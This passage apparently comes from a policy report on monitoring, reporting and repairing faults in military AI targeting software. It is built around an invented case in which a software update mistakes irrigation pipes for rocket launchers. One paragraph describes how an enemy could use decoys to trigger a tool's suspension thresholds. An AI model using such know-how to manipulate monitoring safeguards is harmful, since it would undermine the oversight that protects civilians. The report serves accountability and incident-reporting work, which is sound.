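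Users often notice a fault before an audit does, as the soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps did when the weather changed. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of the error rate. Rao and colleagues report that people tend to ignore feedback requests unless they are unhappy, and may not report a problem if doing so is too much trouble. Reports could therefore fall during a busy week even as errors increase.

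Analysts' reports are better for showing engineers where to look than for measuring how common an error is. Three complaints about fuel lorries in fog, for example, suggest a specific test. An analyst with a queue of targets could quickly report a problem by pressing a single button that sends the case log to the engineers, with room for a one-sentence comment.

### When should staff suspend a tool?

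American rules already require some preparation for detecting malfunctions. DoD Manual 5000.101 calls for a monitoring plan and for criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. Test organisations must enable timely detection of drift and support monitoring of fielded systems, for example with automatic alerts or shutdowns and the ability to return to an earlier version. The manual sets no error rate that should trigger any of these measures. It also excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it would apply to the models in Maven that search images but not to the language model that summarises the results.

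Other guidance covers more but is no more exact. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's toolkit for responsible AI, asks projects to watch for changes in how people use a system and for users who lose their skills. *Principles into Practice*, a British guide, recommends regular performance checks and action on reported malfunctions. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what to do when a monitor found something unusual. A unit that has to decide what to do during an operation will be under pressure to carry on.

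One threshold is unlikely to be enough. The limit in the illustrative Rule 31 G, three misidentifications in the last 20, catches a large jump in errors well. But if the error rate only doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, a given run of 20 has about a one in three chance of triggering the rule. A force could therefore combine a quick rule like this with a slower one based on the audit, such as 13 errors in 150 verified cases. It should respond to some events without waiting for statistics, such as the discovery that a headquarters is running a version nobody has approved.

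More thresholds also mean more false alarms. If 20 headquarters each run a test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, they will raise an average of one false alarm per round. The risk grows if staff repeat the same test every morning on the running total, so they need a statistical method that accounts for repeated testing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that frequent false alarms lead to "alert fatigue", in which people overlook real problems. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, which may be an example.

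Staff can make false alarms less disruptive by responding in steps. After the first alarm, they could require a second source for every recommendation of the affected type. If an audit confirms the problem, they could return to the previous version and suspend the tool only if that version also fails. Returning to the previous version will not help if the cause is snow or a new kind of camouflage, since the older model probably has the same weakness.

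An enemy who learned the thresholds could trigger a suspension deliberately. Three crude decoys, which analysts would easily recognise, might be enough to stop the software's search for launchers on the morning of an attack. A force should therefore keep the thresholds secret and let a commander lift a suspension once analysts have found the cause. It also needs staff who can search for launchers without the software and who practise doing so, or they will lose the skill.

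## How can reports of malfunction lead to better systems and procedures?

A report that targeting software has made a mistake should lead engineers to repair the software and commanders to change the instructions that let the mistake through. The repair is more likely, because a supplier usually has a contract to maintain the software, while nobody has a comparable duty to rewrite the checklist, the rules of engagement or the training course. Several American bodies could pass a lesson from one headquarters to the rest of the force, but none clearly has that job, and the Pentagon has cut most of the programme that came closest to doing it.

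### From the report to the repair

In a hypothetical case, 14 headquarters install version 4.3 of a program that finds targets in drone video. At 09:40 two days later, the program recommends a target that it identifies as a rocket launcher on a farm road, with a confidence score of 0.93. The analyst opens the video, sees a man lift one of the supposed launch tubes off its trailer with one hand, and recognizes it as an irrigation pipe. The analyst rejects the target and presses a button that saves the case log and opens a short form.

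*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes that a first report ask only for what the reporter can reasonably provide, and that each answer be marked as known, estimated or unknown. It also proposes numbering each first report so that later reports can refer to it. For example, an analyst could take a minute to enter the system version (4.3) as known, the number of similar cases that week (two) as estimated, and the cause as unknown. If the form required a cause, the analyst would guess or put off the report until the end of the shift.

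The officer in charge of the shift has to judge how dangerous the fault is and who else is exposed to it. The log shows 31 launcher recommendations since Monday, and a second look at the videos shows pipe trailers in nine of them. Analysts had rejected seven of the nine and approved two. An aircraft struck one of those two on Tuesday evening, and the officer cancels the strike on the other. Seven rejections in 31 recommendations would have triggered a limit like the one in the illustrative Rule 31 G, but the analysts worked different shifts and had entered the reason as "other".

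The brigade commander stops the staff from acting on the program's launcher recommendations but lets them keep using it to find radars. By 11:00 the theatre command has sent all 14 headquarters under it a two-line warning that version 4.3 mistakes irrigation pipes for rocket tubes. Nobody knows the cause yet. If the fault turns out to be local, the other headquarters will have lost a few hours of automatic searching, which is better than a second strike on a farm trailer.

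Before going back to version 4.2, which could destroy evidence, a system administrator copies the model, its settings, the 31 videos and a record of what each analyst saw on screen. The supplier also has to preserve its records, including the list of pictures it used to train version 4.3.

An officer from outside the brigade leads the investigation, with engineers from the supplier and the government. They collect videos of 40 pipe trailers, including some that the program had ignored, and run both versions of the program on them. Version 4.2 labels five as launchers and version 4.3 labels 22, so the update made an old weakness much worse. The supplier had added thousands of pictures of launchers under camouflage nets but no new pictures of farm machinery. Nobody had noticed the weakness in winter because the pipes were in barns.

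On Friday the supplier offers version 4.4, trained on 3,000 more pictures of pipe trailers. It labels only one of the 40 trailers as a launcher. Government testers try it on 100 real launchers and find that it misses 24, whereas version 4.3 missed 10. The model now tends to label tubes beside a field as harmless, so an enemy could hide a launcher by parking it next to crops. The testers reject version 4.4. Two weeks later, they accept version 4.5, which mislabels two trailers and misses 11 launchers.

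If the testers had repeated only the test that version 4.3 failed, they would have approved version 4.4. Commanders might have wanted version 4.4 anyway, because version 4.2 is poor at finding launchers under nets, and an undetected launcher can kill soldiers. If the force has extra drones and analysts, they can reduce the risk of waiting.

The programme office that bought the software signs off on version 4.5 and attaches a note on the errors it still makes. One headquarters runs the new version alongside version 4.2 for a few days before the others install it.

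### Changing what people do

Version 4.5 does not explain why analysts approved two of the trailers. The brigade's checklist told them to confirm every launcher in a second image. Both analysts did so, but their second image came from the same drone flight, 40 seconds later, and showed the same tubes from nearly the same angle. Another harmless object that resembles a launcher could pass the same check.

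That night the brigade commander changes the checklist. The second image must now come from another flight, and the analyst must trace where the vehicle came from, since many of the trailers had left a farmyard that morning. Staff then test the new check at the pace of a normal shift, because they would stop using it within a week if it took an hour per vehicle.

Once the headquarters are back on version 4.2, the theatre commander lets them use its launcher recommendations again under a temporary rule of engagement. Only a division may approve a strike on a launcher that the program found on farmland. The rule expires when version 4.5 arrives, because otherwise it could stay in force long after people have forgotten the reason for it.

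The training command adds pipe trailers to analysts' practice cases. It should also add real launchers parked beside fields, or new analysts will learn to make the same mistake as version 4.4. The lasting lesson for doctrine is that two images from one flight count as one source. The Joint Staff could use one of its faster procedures to add this to its targeting publication.

Each step needs an owner. The following division of work is one possible arrangement, not an existing American rule.

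| Step | Owner | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Analyst | The shift officer has the log and the form |
| Triage | Shift officer | The officer knows the danger and which units share the version |
| Restriction | Unit commander, or theatre commander for all units | Staff know which recommendations they may not use |
| Evidence | System administrator and supplier | Both have copied the model, data and logs |
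| Investigation | Officer from outside the unit | The findings explain the software's error and the human approval |
| Repair | Supplier | Government testers have a new version |
| Repeat test | Testers outside the programme office | The results cover the old fault and what the program did well before |
| Release | Programme office | Every unit has the version and a note on its weaknesses |
| Unit checklist | Unit commander | Staff can complete the new check at normal pace |
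| Rules of engagement | Theatre commander | Units have the order and its expiry date |
| Training | Service training command | Analysts practise on the new cases |
| Doctrine | Joint Staff | The publication includes the lesson, or a memo explains why not |

An officer at the theatre command should keep the case open until every owner has either made a change or explained in writing why none is needed. Otherwise the supplier will deliver version 4.5, somebody will mark the report as resolved, and the checklist will stay the same. A correction can easily get stuck between offices, as the analyst's note about the Minab school did.

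### The Military Targeting Committee

The Military Targeting Committee, which deals with targeting questions common to the services and commands, is probably the American body best suited to spreading the lesson about second images. Under its instruction of August 2026, issues are nominated, members vote on them, and an annual plan sets out the work. The theatre command could nominate a question such as when two images count as independent, which has a good chance of attracting votes because it affects every headquarters, whatever software it uses. A fault in one version of one program might not attract votes, and an annual plan would be far too slow to deal with it.

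The committee has a Targeting Automation Subcommittee, which may convene groups on AI but cannot direct resources. If such a group agreed that every targeting display should show which flight an image came from, it could not make the programme office pay the supplier to change the display. The recommendation would need a sponsor with a budget, and if the office had already spent its money on new functions, analysts might wait a long time for the change.

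Allied members also take part in the committee. They can raise faults they have found, and they hear about changes in American practice that will affect combined operations.

### What command investigations ask

If Tuesday's strike on the trailer killed the farmer who owned it, the death would start a separate process. According to Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School*, a Pentagon instruction requires an initial review of every report of civilian harm, to check whether American forces were operating at about that time and place. If they were, an assessment decides whether they "more likely than not" caused the harm. Many inquiries end there, without determining why the program misidentified the trailer as a launcher.

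Some cases go on to a command investigation, often called a 15-6 after the Army regulation that governs it. A commander appoints an officer and lists the questions to answer. Just Security proposes questions for the Minab inquiry, including why any error in identification occurred, what precautions the attackers took and what would prevent a repeat. In the farmer's case, the commander should also ask which version of the software was running, what else it had mislabelled and what the approving analyst could see. An officer who isn't asked those questions might reasonably conclude that the analyst followed the checklist and close the file.

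A two-year study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute reviewed more than 200 investigations that Central Command had released under the Freedom of Information Act. The study, published in February 2020, found that investigators often relied on flawed or outdated military records. They rarely visited the site or spoke to survivors, and they tended to distrust information from journalists and aid groups. Many had come from other duties without training in how to interview witnesses or investigate civilian harm.

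The study covers only one command's released files, so it cannot show how other commands worked or what the withheld files contained. But a study the Pentagon commissioned from the research organisation RAND also found in 2022 that the department used incomplete data. These habits would matter in the farmer's case, because investigators who watched only the drone video would see what the analysts saw, while a neighbour could tell them by phone that the tubes were irrigation pipes.

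The rules on independence are fairly weak. The instruction bars a unit directly involved in an incident from assessing it, but sets no such condition for any investigation that follows. The Pentagon nevertheless chose an outsider for the Minab investigation. The commander's attitude also influences which questions investigators think are worth asking. A junior investigator needs some courage to look for a pattern if senior officers have already denied that anything went wrong.

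### Near misses and lessons learned

No civilian-harm inquiry would examine the seven cases in which analysts rejected a trailer, because nobody was hurt. But those cases were the best chance to prevent the strike. If somebody had collected reports of the first few by Tuesday afternoon, the aircraft might not have attacked that evening.

CNA (2025), a research organisation that works for the US military, defines near misses as events that could have had serious consequences but had few or none. The Pentagon asked CNA to examine how the department handles reports of near misses, study how companies and other agencies use such reports, and recommend improvements. The work supports the department's safety councils. Studying near misses would also work well in targeting, where many recommendations are rejected and each rejection is recorded.

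The armed services already have safety centres that investigate the causes of accidents such as aircraft crashes. Their investigators can promise witnesses that commanders will not use their statements to punish them, and a separate inquiry deals with blame. An analyst would probably speak more freely to a safety investigator than to an officer conducting an Army Regulation 15-6 investigation. But the centres may not consider targeting errors part of their job, because a missile that hits the trailer its crew aimed at is not an accident in the way a crash is.

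The Pentagon also keeps a joint database of lessons learned. An entry about irrigation pipes would help a headquarters that searched for it, but one that hasn't heard of the fault has no reason to search. The theatre command's warning worked because it went to every headquarters that had version 4.3. A database is more useful later, to people looking for examples when they write a course or a test.

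### The civilian-harm programme

The American programme for reducing civilian harm came closest to linking investigation with changes in procedure. The Pentagon adopted its action plan in 2022, the year after the mistaken drone strike in Kabul. About 200 people worked on the programme, including roughly 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon and others at the regional commands. ProPublica describes a strategy in which staff would map where civilians were before an attack, find out what had gone wrong after reports of harm, and use the lessons in training.

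Joint Special Operations Command, which runs some of the most sensitive raids, seems to have done much of this by early 2025. Its commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, ordered "comprehensive lookbacks" at mistaken strikes, required changes based on the findings and introduced new training. The evidence is the notes of Wes Bryant, who worked with Bradley's staff and later became a public critic of the administration. Bryant therefore had reason to present the programme favourably, but he was also in a position to see the changes.

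The Trump administration then cut about 90 per cent of the programme, according to former staff. Most commands kept no more than one adviser. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. The Pentagon cannot formally close the centre without Congress, but Bryant says it has no mission, mandate or budget. A former adviser recalled a budget of $7 million. For fiscal 2027 the department requested more than 300 times that sum for Maven and a related platform.

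Reviewing mistaken strikes can reveal patterns without delaying later attacks. An adviser who compares 20 of them, for example, may notice that in six the second image came from the same flight as the first. Critics of the programme argued that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders too slow to adapt. Their argument is reasonable for approvals before a strike, which take time when a target may move, but much weaker for reviews done afterwards.

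### Engineers and evaluators at headquarters

In the invented case, two days passed between the update and the first report. An engineer sitting with the analysts might have heard a joke about farm equipment on Monday afternoon. In their July 2026 study for CSET, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco credit much of the 18th Airborne Corps' success with Maven to a team of operators, software engineers and evaluators who developed the software together. They recommend that other commands copy or adapt this arrangement.

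The study also recommends that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office collect and share such lessons. The office would fund support teams at the combatant commands, staffed by people who know about data and evaluation. Forces would introduce new tools in exercises and real operations, so that users could report back to engineers and improve tactics and procedures. The study argues that speeding up a process seldom improves operations much unless the force also changes who decides, who validates and how people supervise.

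Their detailed cases concern ammunition supply and air mission planning, where a mistake usually shows up when a lorry arrives empty or a pilot lacks a qualification, whereas a wrong target can go undiscovered forever. The evaluators at each command would therefore need time and drones to check a random sample of targeting recommendations, as well as help users with their complaints.

The chief digital and AI office has to meet the 30-day deadline for fielding new models, so if it also pays the evaluators, they may hesitate to recommend suspending a model it has just delivered. The evaluators could also report to the theatre commander, who bears the consequences of a bad recommendation. Engineers who work beside analysts every day may become less impartial, which is a good reason to have someone else run the repeat test.

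Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that units often hesitate to share data because others might misunderstand it or find mistakes in it. Commands would probably hesitate to share reports of their own errors for the same reasons, and they would have more at stake.

### Reporting without punishment

Civil aviation has dealt with this reluctance for decades. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport, and all 92 people aboard died. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

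The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites it as a precedent for reporting problems with AI. Pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration. This separates the people who read a report from the regulator that could punish its author. In a military version, reports could go to a safety centre or a test organisation, since neither commands the analyst or buys the software.

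European law goes further by requiring some reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that the EU's aviation rules combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, and protect reporters by removing names and maintaining a "just culture", in which people are not punished for honest mistakes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also considers what compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels can each contribute. A force could require a report whenever a wrong recommendation reached a commander for approval, and let analysts decide whether to report errors caught earlier.

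Targeting is a harder case than flying because the error may have killed someone, and the report may contain evidence of a crime. Protection should cover an analyst who misread a video or admits approving a target too quickly, but not an officer who knowingly switched off a warning or deleted a log. The rule has to make this distinction before the first serious case, or analysts will assume they will be punished and keep quiet.

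Removing names may not hide who wrote a report if only three analysts work the night shift. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests replacing free text with categories broad enough that each contains many reports. But an engineer who read only "vehicle misidentified" would not know to look for irrigation pipes. The force could circulate the broad category widely and give the detailed log only to the people repairing the software or investigating the strike.

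### A military programme and the supplier's records

In May 2026 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives proposed a Pentagon programme to report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would cover faults that arise in development, testing, purchase or use, according to the summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. According to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an incident would include an event in which AI "could foreseeably cause" unintended harm, so the seven rejected trailers would probably count. A single official would manage the programme, and soldiers, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could all make protected reports.

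Wiley, which advises government contractors, thinks the definitions are extremely broad and the protection weaker than contractors may hope. A company that reports in good faith would "not, on the basis of that report alone," face adverse action on its contract, but the Pentagon could still act on what it found in a later investigation. That seems right if the company had concealed a known defect, but a cautious lawyer might advise companies to report as little as possible. Wiley also thinks suppliers could become more reluctant to share unfinished models.

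The proposal would give the department a place to send the report on version 4.3 and someone to analyse it. It also calls for sharing lessons learned, but a unit can receive a lesson without changing its checklist. Another section would have the Pentagon set requirements for the "rapid revalidation" of AI systems that influence the use of force. Such requirements could have brought version 4.5 into service sooner, but they could also have let version 4.4 through if "rapid" came to mean testing only the part that had changed.

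The programme was not yet law on 8 December, when negotiators released a compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Senate committee's separate idea for a repository of failures and near misses would meet part of the same need.

Investigators would still depend on the supplier. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have full documentation of their systems and the access they need to diagnose faults, while public incident databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered. In the invented case, only the supplier knew that it had added pictures of netted launchers but none of farm machinery. Without the supplier's record of this, the investigators could have shown that version 4.3 was worse but could not have explained why.

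The Pentagon can use its contracts to settle in advance how suppliers will help investigate malfunctions. A draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act committed developers to reporting the chain of events behind a serious incident and analysing its root cause. The act does not apply to military systems, but a defence ministry could copy the wording. It would also need the right to keep a copy of each model, test it on government computers, and inspect the training records under confidentiality. Suppliers would object that such access exposes trade secrets, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. Limiting access to named investigators would meet much of that objection. If a supplier refused even limited access, commanders would have to trust a program whose failures nobody outside the supplier could explain.

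### Telling allies and legislatures

An ally using version 4.3 also needs the warning on Wednesday morning. The two-line message contains no image or location, so the theatre command could write it from the start in a form that allies may read. Officials have to remove secret sources from longer reports before sharing them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that a language model could prepare the edited versions for partner nations, a narrow task in which invented facts are less likely. A person would still have to check that the model had not removed an important detail, such as the version number.

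The theatre command can tell every user which of a system's recommendations to distrust but share the detailed test results only with a smaller group, because an enemy could use them to exploit the system's weaknesses.

Legislators usually hear about malfunctions late, if at all. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber weapons. The notice would confirm that someone had assessed proportionality and would identify the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects, but it would leave out the underlying secret evidence. Because this deadline runs from authorisation, a version for malfunctions would need to run from a different event, such as a force confirming that a faulty recommendation contributed to a strike.

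Secrecy laws are a larger obstacle than the deadline. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia and concluded that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to classified material often exclude particular ongoing operations. Legislatures would have to create an exception, and defence committees may need different rules from the intelligence committees that make up most of the comparison.

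A written notice is also easy to fill with reassuring phrases, so Malik and colleagues would let the oversight body hold closed sessions to question the technical staff who reviewed the system. They acknowledge that legislators tend to neglect this kind of work because it takes time and wins little attention, and that nobody has tested whether a dated notice would change that. In the invented case, the committee would hear about the Tuesday strike by Saturday. It could later ask the testers why they turned down version 4.4, and the brigade commander whether analysts were still taking their second image from the same flight.
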